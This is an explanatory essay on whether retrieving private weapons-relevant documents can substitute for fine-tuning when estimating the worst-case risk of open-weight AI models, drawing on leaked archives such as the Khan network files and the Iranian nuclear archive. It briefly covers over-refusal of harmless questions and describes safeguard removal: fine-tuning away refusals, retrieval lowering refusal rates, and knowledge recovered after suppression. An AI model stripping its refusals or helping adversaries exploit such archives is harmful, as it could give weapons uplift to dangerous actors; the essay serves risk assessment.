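# Private Weapons-Relevant Documents, Retrieval, and the Risk Estimates for Open-Weight AI Models

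## How does giving a model documents to search differ from fine-tuning it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so some developers try to estimate beforehand how much harm it could help with. They train a copy of it on dangerous subjects and measure how capable the copy becomes. OpenAI researchers did this with the company's gpt-oss model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025). Such an estimate depends on the training the developer tried and the data it had. Someone else may hold documents the developer has never seen, and may not need to train the model on them, because ordinary software can search the documents and pass the relevant pages to the model with each question. Whether the developer's estimate still holds for that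 person depends on how far search and training can substitute for each other.

### Terms

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps these numbers on its own servers, and people send requests through an app or a programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concludes that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models and that developers find it harder to monitor how people use them.

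Uplift is how much better a person or team does with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that posed by existing models and tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or no release. One of OpenAI's thresholds is "High", which a model reaches in biology when it can give novices meaningful uplift towards creating known biological threats. Having novices try to create such threats would be unsafe, so developers use proxy tests, which are harmless tests whose scores are used to estimate the dangerous ability. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran were proxy tests. In some, the model had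 to work out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong.

### Retrieval, step by step

Suppose an elevator company has never published its maintenance manuals. A mechanic asks a general-purpose model what fault code 41 means on a 2009 door controller, but the manual was not in the model's training text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), observes that models in this position tend to invent an answer.

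Retrieval means finding passages in a document collection and placing them in the model's input, leaving the parameters unchanged. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the manuals into passages and builds an index of them. The simplest method splits the text after a fixed number of words, which will cut some repair procedures in half. More careful methods look for natural breaks in the text. The index can match a question to passages by shared words, which suits part numbers and fault codes, or by similar meaning, which can connect "the doors keep reopening" to a passage headed "closure faults". Many systems use both.

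When the mechanic asks a question, the software compares it with the index and puts the best-matching passages in the model's input next to the question. The model then generates an answer from all of that text. If θ stands for the parameters, q for the question and d for the retrieved passages, retrieval changes the answer's probability distribution from P<sub>θ</sub>(answer | q) to P<sub>θ</sub>(answer | q, d) but leaves θ unchanged.

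One search often doesn't retrieve enough. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026), a paper on retrieval over the maintenance manual of a Cessna 172, cites an earlier finding that work on a single connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 sections of the manual and another 11 supplements. A system that fetches only two or three passages will miss most of that material. Early retrieval systems typically searched only once per question, according to *ITER* (2026), a paper on search by AI agents. In newer systems, search is a tool, a program that the model can call by writing a request in its output. Software runs the request and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then generates either another request or a final answer. So if the passage on fault 41 refers to a wiring diagram, the model can request the diagram next.

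A model working in such a loop is at least a simple agent. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from fixed pipelines by who controls the sequence of steps. The designer of a fixed pipeline sets the sequence in advance, while in an agent the model's output determines whether to search again, what to search for, and when to stop. They don't think more freedom is always better, since a fixed pipeline may use fewer resources and be more reliable for a simple question.

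### Fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's parameters. For the elevator company it would usually begin with turning the manuals into examples, such as a question about fault 41 paired with the correct answer. The training program feeds in the question and checks what probability the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer. From those probabilities it computes a loss:

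L(θ) = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log P<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | q, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the t-th token of the correct answer. The loss is small when the model gives that answer a high probability. The program calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss, then adjusts them all slightly by replacing θ with θ − η∇L, where η sets the step size. It repeats this over thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning, the type of fine-tuning that Wallace and colleagues mainly used, replaces the reference answer with a score for the model's output and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

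When training ends, the company can lock the manuals away again. The model receives only the mechanic's question, q, and its answer comes from P<sub>θ′</sub>(answer | q), where θ′ are the new parameters. Whatever the model learned from the manuals is now somewhere in θ′, without a record of which page it came from.

A cheaper variant leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones, an adapter, that modifies their effect.

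### What each route costs

Much of the work in fine-tuning is preparing the examples. *Industrial-Instruction* (Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026) started from 906 public Panasonic documents totaling 7,525 pages. The software failed to extract the text properly from 291 pages, mostly because of tables, and such failures would hurt retrieval just as much. A language model then wrote about 24,000 multiple-choice questions from the remaining pages, and filters removed over 40% of them. With an open-weight model writing the questions, the computing cost only about $3. A second run with a closed-weight model cost about $330 and gave much cleaner output.

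Fine-tuning was less predictable. Training adapters left the small model, which has four billion parameters, at about 28.5% on the test questions, while retraining every parameter raised its score to about 42%. Simple retrieval also left the score at about 28.5%, so neither retrieval nor fine-tuning is sure to help a model this small. Full retraining on the cheap examples lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge by 1.26 percentage points, whereas the expensive examples lowered it by almost nothing. Someone fine-tuning a model has to know to check for that kind of damage.

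In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) combined retrieval with fine-tuning. They kept a retrieval system fixed and trained adapters to answer from the passages it found in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used server program. They used 3,614 hand-checked training examples. They trained the adapters on a single data-center graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, but judged full fine-tuning too resource-intensive for the number of variants they wanted to compare. On the same machine, their best adapted models took around 0.6 seconds per question, including the search.

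Neither method is expensive by a company's standards, and the bigger difference is probably that retrieval takes less skill. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a training service, plus somebody who can construct good examples and tell whether the run worked. Retrieval requires none of these, but it does need legible documents and a search that finds the right page. Its failures can also be hard to diagnose because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the search missed the evidence or the model failed to use it. Neither of the two studies timed beginners using either method, so the claim about skill is an inference from the steps involved, not a measured result.

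When the elevator company revises a manual, a retrieval system needs the new pages in its index, while a fine-tuned model needs another training run. However, a retrieval system has to run a search for every question, and it only works while the documents are available.

### Refusals, knowledge and skill with tools

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, add knowledge, or improve its skill at using tools. Wallace and colleagues did all three to gpt-oss, with separate training data for each. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more dangerous without teaching it dangerous facts. This matters here because retrieval can substitute for only some of what fine-tuning does.

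Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a cautious model might decline to discuss an elevator's door interlocks even with the mechanic who services them. Putting the elevator's manual in a searchable index doesn't undo that training. Retrieved text can change how often a model refuses, but studies have found effects in both directions. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), a comparison of models with and without retrieval, found that refusal rates fell on all four of its benchmarks once the models had access to outside information. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful text among the retrieved passages could make models refuse harmless questions. Retrieval therefore looks like an unreliable way to remove refusals.

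Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Because these models exist, refusals are less of an obstacle to misuse than they seem. A worst-case estimate for retrieval should therefore start with a model that doesn't refuse and measure what the documents add to it.

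Retrieval is meant to supply knowledge. If the manual gives the meaning of fault 41, the model can use it without having trained on it. But a passage supplies only what is written in it. An instruction to check the controller's relay helps only if the model, or the mechanic, already knows what a relay is and how one fails. According to Casper and colleagues, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Experiments are needed to show how much of that background a document can make up for, and the answer could easily differ between a fault code and a whole branch of engineering.

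Skill with tools means writing a useful search request, noticing that a result is about the wrong model of controller, following a cross-reference, and knowing when to stop. Training puts this skill into the model's parameters, and Tang and colleagues describe several systems that acquire it through reinforcement learning. Giving a model documents to search doesn't teach it this skill, but the actor may not have to train it, because developers now do so before releasing their models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use a browsing tool, and Wallace and colleagues trained it further to try to improve its browsing. A fixed pipeline requires even less skill from the model, since the software does the searching.

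### Searching the web and searching a private collection

The word "retrieval" covers text from any source. Bengio and colleagues define it with two examples, web search results and a company's internal database. The two are interchangeable for most technical purposes, but benchmarks for office work distinguish between them. *DRBench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks in simulated companies, separates the facts an agent should find on the web from those it should find in the company's own files. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) tests systems on a sales task with web search only and with internal search tools added.

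For release decisions, a private collection means documents that one actor holds and that are neither on the public web nor in the model developer's possession. The elevator manuals meet this definition. A model searching the web might find forum posts about fault 41, or a rival's manual with a similar code, but however well it searches, it will never find the page that explains the fault.

Whether documents are public or private matters a lot to a developer estimating the worst case. If the developer gives its test copy a browser, as OpenAI did, the copy can find whatever a model can find on the open web, so the test score at least partly includes the contribution of public documents. The developer can't train on a private collection or put it behind the search tool, so a browsing test measures how well the model searches and what the public web contains, but not what the private documents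 would add.

Private documents don't necessarily lead to more uplift. The elevator company's mechanics already have the manuals, so uplift is only the help the model adds by finding the right page among thousands, connecting it to another, and explaining it to someone without the training to follow it. That could help a new mechanic a lot but add very little for one with twenty years on the job.

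With a closed-weight model, the retrieved passages go to the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor for misuse. An open-weight model can run on the company's own machines, so the documents can stay there. Bengio and colleagues count this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights, and the elevator company would probably choose an open-weight model for that reason. Running the model locally also means that the developer has no way of learning, after release, which private collections people are searching with it.

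## Who might hold private weapons-relevant documents, and what would a model add?

A private collection matters to a release decision only if someone who might build a weapon holds it and a model would help that person use it. Four kinds of holder are plausible. State weapons programs routinely write such documents, and people who leave those programs may keep copies. Armed groups, smugglers and foreign intelligence services can steal or capture files. Companies and laboratories have unpublished dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. Documents also move between these holders, and once several copies exist, recovering them all is very hard.

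### Collections that existed or leaked

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the founder of Pakistan's nuclear program, ran a smuggling network that supplied Libya, North Korea and Iran. Three Swiss engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, worked for the network and later for the CIA. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, report that the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence against them, about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. According to the news service Swissinfo, the government said it acted for the sake of international security. Albright and Rietz partly attribute the decision to American pressure.

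Copies of the files survived the destruction. Some turned up in the federal prosecutor's office, and foreign governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had others that the order didn't apply to. The Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* cites an allegation that the files included an electronic design for a Pakistani nuclear weapon, and mentions reports that the same design was on the network's computers in Bangkok and several other cities. When the court case ended in 2012, the Tinners were still suspected of having kept nuclear designs.

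In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse outside Tehran and took part of Iran's state nuclear archive. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that they took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, which Israeli officials estimated was about a fifth of the whole archive. Israel then shared what it had learned with the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain, Germany and the IAEA, according to *Iran's great nuclear deception*, an account in the Israeli outlet Ynet. Iran calls the whole story a fabrication. Arnold and colleagues, who examined samples in Tel Aviv, concluded that Iran's program had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood.

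The Iraqi case is odder because the US government published the documents itself. American forces had captured 48,000 boxes of them, according to *Iraqi Documents Are Put on Web, and Search Is On* (Shane, 2006). Under pressure from Congress, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began posting them online in March 2006. It started with nine documents out of more than two million, according to the security news site OODA Loop (2006). ODNI's *Office of the Director of National Intelligence Releases Captured Documents* (2006) describes a review before release to hold back anything that might damage national security.

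The review missed some sensitive documents. Kerr's *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* reports that in April the head of the UN inspectors for Iraq objected to a file about chemical weapons, which came down about a week later. In November ODNI closed the site after the *New York Times* reported that other documents on it could help someone develop nuclear weapons. Reviewers had cleared those documents too, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*. Accounts differ on whether anyone had warned Washington about them. NPR (2006) reported that the IAEA protested when the nuclear documents first appeared in September, but an IAEA official told Kerr that inspectors had raised their concern only inside the agency. Kerr's account seems more reliable because it comes from someone at the agency.

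This collection was public while the site was up. After the site closed, anyone who had downloaded the files had documents that newcomers could no longer get there. So a developer can't always tell whether a document counts as private, even when it knows the document exists.

The documents on the laptop that Syrian rebels found in 2014 were probably already public. The rebels took the laptop from a hideout in Idlib province after Islamic State fighters fled, and passed it to the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Its owner was a Tunisian member of the group with a background in chemistry and physics, according to The Jerusalem Post, and it contained a 19-page document on biological weapons. MaltaToday's *Islamic State ‘laptop of death’ reveals WMD aspirations* reports more than 35,000 files in total. However, the Stimson Center's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation Project Information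 Sheet cited in World Mic* (2014) quotes a news article claiming that everything on the laptop was already publicly available online. If that's right, a developer testing its model with a web browser could in principle have covered the same material.

The Iranian and Iraqi documents came from state programs, as did the Pakistani weapon design allegedly found among the Khan network's files. They then spread through smugglers, thieves, or officials who misjudged what was safe to release. The discussion below of former employees who keep copies and companies that lose unpublished research is mostly inference.

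### Private documents in a taxonomy of threat actors

A developer's worst-case estimate depends on which adversary the developer assumes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave the adversary vague. Two companies can then appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different adversaries. Zhang proposes that developers describe the adversary before testing, using six attributes, each with ranked tiers.

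| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
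| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

A profile combines one tier from each row. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, so there are 12,500 possible profiles. Zhang's example for biological and similar threats is a radicalized graduate researcher with the profile [S<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>, I<sub>2</sub>, F<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>4</sub>], where the letters stand for the six attributes in the order above. This person has fairly good domain knowledge (P<sub>3</sub>) and several months to spend (T<sub>4</sub>), but works alone (C<sub>1</sub>) with almost no money (F<sub>1</sub>).

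The taxonomy doesn't mention private documents by name, but they fit better under operational infrastructure than under prior domain knowledge. Zhang defines prior domain knowledge as expertise the actor already has, independent of what AI can provide, so a thief who can't understand the archive he stole belongs on its lowest tier. Operational infrastructure covers digital as well as physical assets. Its lowest tier includes freely downloadable datasets. The next tier, "Privileged", includes restricted resources such as proprietary codebases, and presumably private collections too.

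That still doesn't capture whether someone holds private documents, which is what matters for retrieval. The graduate researcher is already on the Privileged tier because of access to a shared university laboratory. If the same person also had a stolen archive, all six entries could stay the same. A developer could build a test around this profile, follow Zhang's method faithfully, and never consider the archive. The gap would be easy to close, since Zhang designed the taxonomy so that others can add rows. The actor tiers published by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and the developer Z.AI do mention proprietary data.

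Developers' own policies are no more help. Zhang collected the descriptions of adversaries in twelve companies' safety policies, and none of the passages he quotes mentions documents that the actor might hold. Four of the twelve don't characterize an actor for either of the two kinds of threat he studied. The rest mostly describe actors by their skill, education and resources, with phrases like "a non-subject matter expert" and "low to medium resourced actors".

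The taxonomy is more useful for comparing the difficulty of retrieval and fine-tuning. It places connecting a model to outside tools and augmenting its knowledge in the third tier of technical sophistication, and changing its weights in the fourth. This fits the inference that retrieval takes less skill than fine-tuning, but Zhang based the tiers on an existing vocabulary for cyber threats and checked them against course curricula, so they aren't independent evidence from people attempting either. Citing work by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, he also puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million band. An actor with far less money might still be able to search a collection with a model that somebody else has trained.

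### Can't the holder just read them?

The most serious objection to worrying about retrieval is that someone who has the documents can already read them and search them with ordinary software. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text without material on biological threats, and found that the models could still answer questions about it when given a relevant passage. But they note in a footnote that wherever a tool for finding such passages is available, a person could use it directly, so the model would probably offer limited uplift.

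As a matter of accounting they are right, for the same reason as with the elevator company's mechanics, who already had the manuals. The uplift from the model is

P(success | documents, search, model) − P(success | documents, search)

and whatever the documents achieve on their own appears in both terms and cancels. An evaluator who compares a model with documents to a person without documents would credit the model with the archive's share.

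How much a model would add depends on how hard the documents are to use. O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the relevant abstract, so a human reader of that abstract would have needed little help. But an abstract is short, and in their test somebody had already picked out the right one, whereas a reader of the Iranian or Iraqi collection would have had to find the relevant material in a much larger body of documents.

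The volume of documents is a real obstacle for a small group in a hurry. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 46 forty-hour weeks to read the paper part of the Iranian haul. Israel gave the job to dozens of translators, experts and analysts, with help from military intelligence. Shane reported that the congressman who pushed for publication of the Iraqi documents hoped online volunteers would do translation and analysis that might take the government decades. A patient adversary could spend a year reading, which Zhang's longest time horizon allows.

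Ordinary search removes part of this obstacle without any model, but it works best for people who know which words to look for. Ynet reports that internal Iranian documents referred to the Natanz nuclear site as "Kashan", so someone searching only for "Natanz" could have missed many relevant pages. A model that can search repeatedly might find a page linking the two names and then search for the other one. A careful human could do the same, but more slowly. Neither could search some of the material this way. About 8,500 of the Iranian pages were handwritten, and most of the discs had no labels. Software that fails on some printed pages would probably do worse on handwriting.

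Iranian officials can read Persian and Iraqi officials could read Arabic, so neither would need a model to translate their own documents. A foreign group that stole the same files might not be able to start without a translation. The model would still add less than this suggests, because translation software already exists and a reader who doesn't know the original language is unlikely to catch mistakes in technical passages.

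Keyword search is less useful for working out how documents relate to each other. A Western intelligence source told Ynet that analysts had for years seen various Iranian programs without always understanding the overall context, and that the archive showed how they were connected. These professionals had other sources, so the connections can't have been obvious. A model that reads thousands of pages and relates them to each other could save a less capable holder a lot of work. But in this case the analysts needed additional documents to see the connections. Israel left roughly four-fifths of the archive behind, and Arnold and colleagues still had a long list of open questions after examining samples. If the answer is on a page that nobody took, a model can't retrieve it and may invent one instead.

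The objection looks weakest when the holder needs explanations. People write internal documents for colleagues and leave out what those colleagues already know. Zhang borrows three nested levels of knowledge from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge: general knowledge of a field, expert knowledge of a discipline, and knowledge specific to weapons. A private collection is most likely to supply the weapons-specific knowledge. A general-purpose model has learned a great deal of the other two, and it can answer follow-up questions until the reader understands the page. Search software can only return more pages, which the reader may not understand either. This argument is based on how the tools work, and human trials would have to show how much the explanations help in practice.

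### Materials, equipment and practical skill

Explanations don't provide materials or equipment. Documents were only part of what the Khan network sold. The Tinners pleaded guilty to supplying goods as well as expertise for Libya's nuclear weapons program, and judges in the case presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, mostly from the network. Iran had its complete archive, the scientists who wrote it and the budget of a state, but according to Ynet it had never finished a warhead. This suggests that having the files is far from having a weapon, though the evidence is limited because the Iranian government ordered a halt to most of the program in late 2003. American officials and terrorism experts made the same point about the Syrian laptop.

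People disagree more about hands-on skill. Zhang's tiers of domain knowledge draw on *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Ouagrham-Gormley, who identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programs. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't easily write down and usually learn through practice. If she is right, neither an archive nor a model that explains it can help a beginner very much.

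Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND), think this barrier gives false comfort. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive, and argue that models can put into words much of what goal-directed technical work requires. In dialogues with three 2024 models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance for a demanding virology task.

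The dialogues can't settle whether a novice would succeed with accurate guidance, but they do weaken the claim that text can never convey practical skill. If Brent and McKelvey are even partly right, the model may already contain some of what a private document leaves out. Retrieval would then add less on topics the model covers well and more on whatever is specific to the private program.

### Which holders would gain most?

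There appears to be no public case of anyone using a language model to search a private collection to build a weapon, so any ranking of holders is inference. The Khan, Iranian, Iraqi and Syrian files show that such collections exist and spread, but they all surfaced before capable models were widely available, so they don't show what a model would have added. The lack of a public case is not very reassuring, because someone running an open-weight model on their own computer would leave little for outsiders to notice.

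State programs probably gain the least from retrieval itself, because they employ the people who wrote the documents and can fine-tune a model on their own files instead. A model might still help them train new staff or recover forgotten work. Zhang notes that in early 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed-weight Claude Opus 4.6 might assist "moderately-resourced state programs", but that concern was about the model's general capabilities, not about giving it a state's archive.

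A former employee needs little help with their own specialty but might need a lot with a colleague's. Large programs divide their work, so one engineer's copy of the files could cover many subjects that the engineer never worked on. Iran's 2003 plan to reorganize its program called for moving 70% of the workforce to a successor organization, according to Ynet. Presumably at least some of the others left nuclear work, but what they knew or kept isn't public.

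For laboratory and company documents, how much a model adds depends a lot on whether the holder is an insider. Zhang suggests that a model would give his graduate researcher relatively little knowledge, but might matter more as a collaborator or planning aid. The same should apply to a scientist searching their own group's unpublished results. An insider may also have access to equipment, so even modest help could matter more than it would to someone without a laboratory. An outsider who steals the laboratory's files is more like a group with a captured archive.

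Such groups have the most to gain in understanding, since the files may be in a foreign language, full of unfamiliar code names, and written for specialists. They're also the least likely to have the materials, equipment and practical skill that a weapon requires, so a large gain in understanding might produce almost no gain in capability. A group that has captured or stolen files and also has some trained people and a place to work is more worrying. Ouagrham-Gormley calls such people sub-experts, meaning that they have advanced theoretical knowledge of a discipline but no practical experience with weapons. They could judge many of the model's answers and would know what to ask next. The owner of the Syrian laptop, who was trained in chemistry and physics and had a document about biology, arguably came close to this description, except that his document was apparently already on the web.

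## How far can retrieval replace knowledge stored in the weights?

A group that has captured an archive can train an open-weight model on the files or let the model search them. A developer that fine-tunes its own model before release is testing the first method, which may be the weaker one. In experiments on harmless subjects, searching mostly gave better answers than training when a single passage could answer the question. There is less evidence for harder questions, and much of it comes from models far smaller than the best open-weight ones.

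### Teaching a model new facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, liken retrieval to taking an exam with the textbook at hand, and fine-tuning to only studying it beforehand. They tested three open-weight models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters. To find facts the models were unlikely to have seen, they took Wikipedia articles on US events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from short passages of these articles, and the researchers checked them by hand, leaving 910 questions.

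The researchers tested each model without help, with retrieved passages, and after fine-tuning on the articles. The fine-tuning continued the models' original training, predicting the next token of raw text, so it needed no question-and-answer pairs. In another version, they trained on several paraphrases of each passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on the articles | Fine-tuned on paraphrases | Fine-tuned on paraphrases, plus retrieval |
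|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval raised the scores by 23 to 42 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the articles helped two of the models a little and made Llama 2 worse. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the articles helped more, which suggests that a model needs to be trained on several wordings of a fact before it can reliably answer questions about it. Producing those paraphrases would be extra work for anyone training on a private archive, where many facts probably appear only once or twice.

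Fine-tuning also made all three models worse at using retrieved passages. Llama 2 scored 58.5% with retrieval alone, but 32.6% with retrieval after training on the original articles.

Retrieval's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for older knowledge. Ovadia and colleagues also used questions on anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and searched Wikipedia for relevant passages. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons. On average, retrieval added about 6 percentage points and fine-tuning about 1.5. The models had presumably read much of this material in pretraining, so there was less for either method to add. A private collection is more like the news test because the model hasn't seen it.

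The news test overstates how well retrieval works, though, because GPT-4 wrote each question from one short passage, so one successful search was enough to answer it. Continued training on raw text is also only one way to fine-tune a model. When Bakhtiari and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter model on Panasonic's documents, retraining it on question-and-answer pairs raised its score considerably, while simple retrieval did not raise it at all. A developer therefore has to try both methods to know which is better.

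*Search From the Start* (2026) describes models of 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters that learned to issue search requests during pretraining. With search, they did better on knowledge-intensive questions than the open-weight models SmolLM3-3B and Qwen2.5-3B did without it, even though those two used orders of magnitude more computing power in pretraining. Search can therefore make up for far less pretraining on factual questions. But only the models trained to search had search in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well SmolLM3-3B and Qwen2.5-3B would do with it.

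Some of the benefit of retrieval on public benchmarks comes from giving models text they were already trained on. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on web text, then let the larger ones search either unseen text or text from their own training data. Searching the training data gave 72–92% of the improvement from searching unseen text. Models evidently can't recall much of their training text without retrieval.

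That percentage doesn't carry over to a private collection. Singh and colleagues used benchmarks that test science, common sense and general knowledge, which many web pages cover, so it hardly matters which pages the model can search. If a fault code appears only in one unpublished manual, its meaning isn't in the training data, so retrieved text can't help the model recall it.

### Where retrieval fails

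Suppose that a question depends on one passage. Let r be the chance that the search finds it, a the chance of a correct answer when it does, and b the chance of a correct answer when it doesn't. Then

P(correct) = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Retrieval can fail because r is low, because the model misreads the passage, which lowers a, or because irrelevant passages mislead the model and lower b below the model's score without search.

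The damage to b can be large enough to cancel the benefit of retrieval. *TriageRAG* (2026) describes a method for training models to answer from retrieved passages in specialist fields. The method keeps some training examples in which the search missed the answer, so that the model learns to fall back on its own knowledge. A model trained this way scored 68.2 on a computer science benchmark, compared with 61.9 for one trained without those examples. Leaving them out lowered the score by 3.3 points in a general scientific field and by 1.1 in medicine.

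*TriageRAG*'s explanation is that a model trained only on passages containing the answer learns to rely on whatever the search returns. When the search often misses, such a model does worse than one with no retrieval. *TriageRAG* also reports that training the search on the questions it failed did not help.

Falling back on training when retrieval fails would be much less useful on a private subject. A model trained on computer science can ignore an irrelevant passage and answer from its weights, but it hasn't been trained on an unpublished manual. At best it can report that it hasn't found the answer. If it guesses instead, a user who doesn't know the subject may not notice.

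Sometimes the search finds the right passage but the model doesn't follow it. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a study of commercial fine-tuning services, cites earlier evidence that models don't reliably adhere to retrieved text, especially when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. If a model learned from a rival company's manual that fault 41 means a blown fuse, it might give that answer even with the right page in its input. Newer models may follow retrieved text more reliably. *Search From the Start* reports that pretraining with search made its models follow retrieved evidence more closely.

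#### Queries that take expertise to write

A new mechanic may describe a fault as "the doors keep reopening" when the manual discusses calibrating a light curtain. Searching by meaning will match some of these descriptions to the right passage. It is less likely to help with an arbitrary code name, because the name's ordinary meaning is unrelated to what it stands for.

An expert also knows what to search for. Someone who knows that a door fault can start in the power supply will search for the power supply. A beginner may never think to, and search software can't return results for a query it never receives. If the model writes the queries, its knowledge of the field replaces the user's, so retrieval still depends on knowledge stored in the weights.

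#### Answers spread over many documents

If an answer needs k passages and each search finds its passage with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of finding all of them is r<sup>k</sup>. The Airbus job mentioned earlier required 62 sections of a manual and 11 supplements. The chance of finding all 73 is about 48% at r = 0.99 and well below one in a thousand at r = 0.9.

These figures are only illustrative, because real searches aren't independent and one page often refers to the next. They still show why a good score on single-passage questions is weak evidence of how well a model would do a job of this kind. Even after finding the pages, the model has to notice when two of them contradict each other and work out which is out of date.

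An agent that searches repeatedly can recover from some of these failures, for example by trying a synonym when a search returns nothing useful. But it has to recognize that something is missing before it will search again. A model that doesn't know a repair normally includes a brake test won't notice that none of the pages it found mentions one.

#### Skill that nobody wrote down

Some manuals include instructions to adjust a part until it runs smoothly. A retrieval system can find that instruction every time, but a beginner still won't know from reading it what "smoothly" sounds like. More searching won't help, because the collection doesn't contain that information.

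Fine-tuning on the same manuals wouldn't enable a model to explain the adjustment either. If a model can explain it, the model learned about similar machines from other sources in pretraining. When the knowledge is missing from both the document collection and the pretraining data, retrieval and fine-tuning both fail, and a developer comparing them would find no difference.

### Models that never learned the subject

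All of these comparisons used models trained on ordinary data. Testing a model with almost no knowledge of the subject helps show how much a document can contribute on its own. O'Brien and colleagues built such models for *Deep Ignorance*, although their main aim was to find a safeguard that would survive fine-tuning.

The safeguard was data filtering, the removal of text on hazardous topics before a model is trained. It appeals to developers of open-weight models because the alternatives are so easy to undo. Training a model to refuse, or suppressing its knowledge after training, leaves that knowledge in the parameters, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, concede that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but still consider it the safer option while safeguards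 added after training remain so weak.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their data, so the researchers could attribute differences in behavior to the filtering. A simple program checked every document against a list of about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological threats. The stricter version removed any document with two or more of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some of them. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

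This filter was deliberately blunt because the researchers preferred losing harmless biology text to keeping harmful text. Filtering accurately at scale is much harder. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labeling huge amounts of text well as the method's critical challenge, and notes that filtering fails if developers find only half of the harmful samples.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

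The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version and scored far below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Their performance on unrelated subjects barely changed.

### How well ignorance withstood fine-tuning

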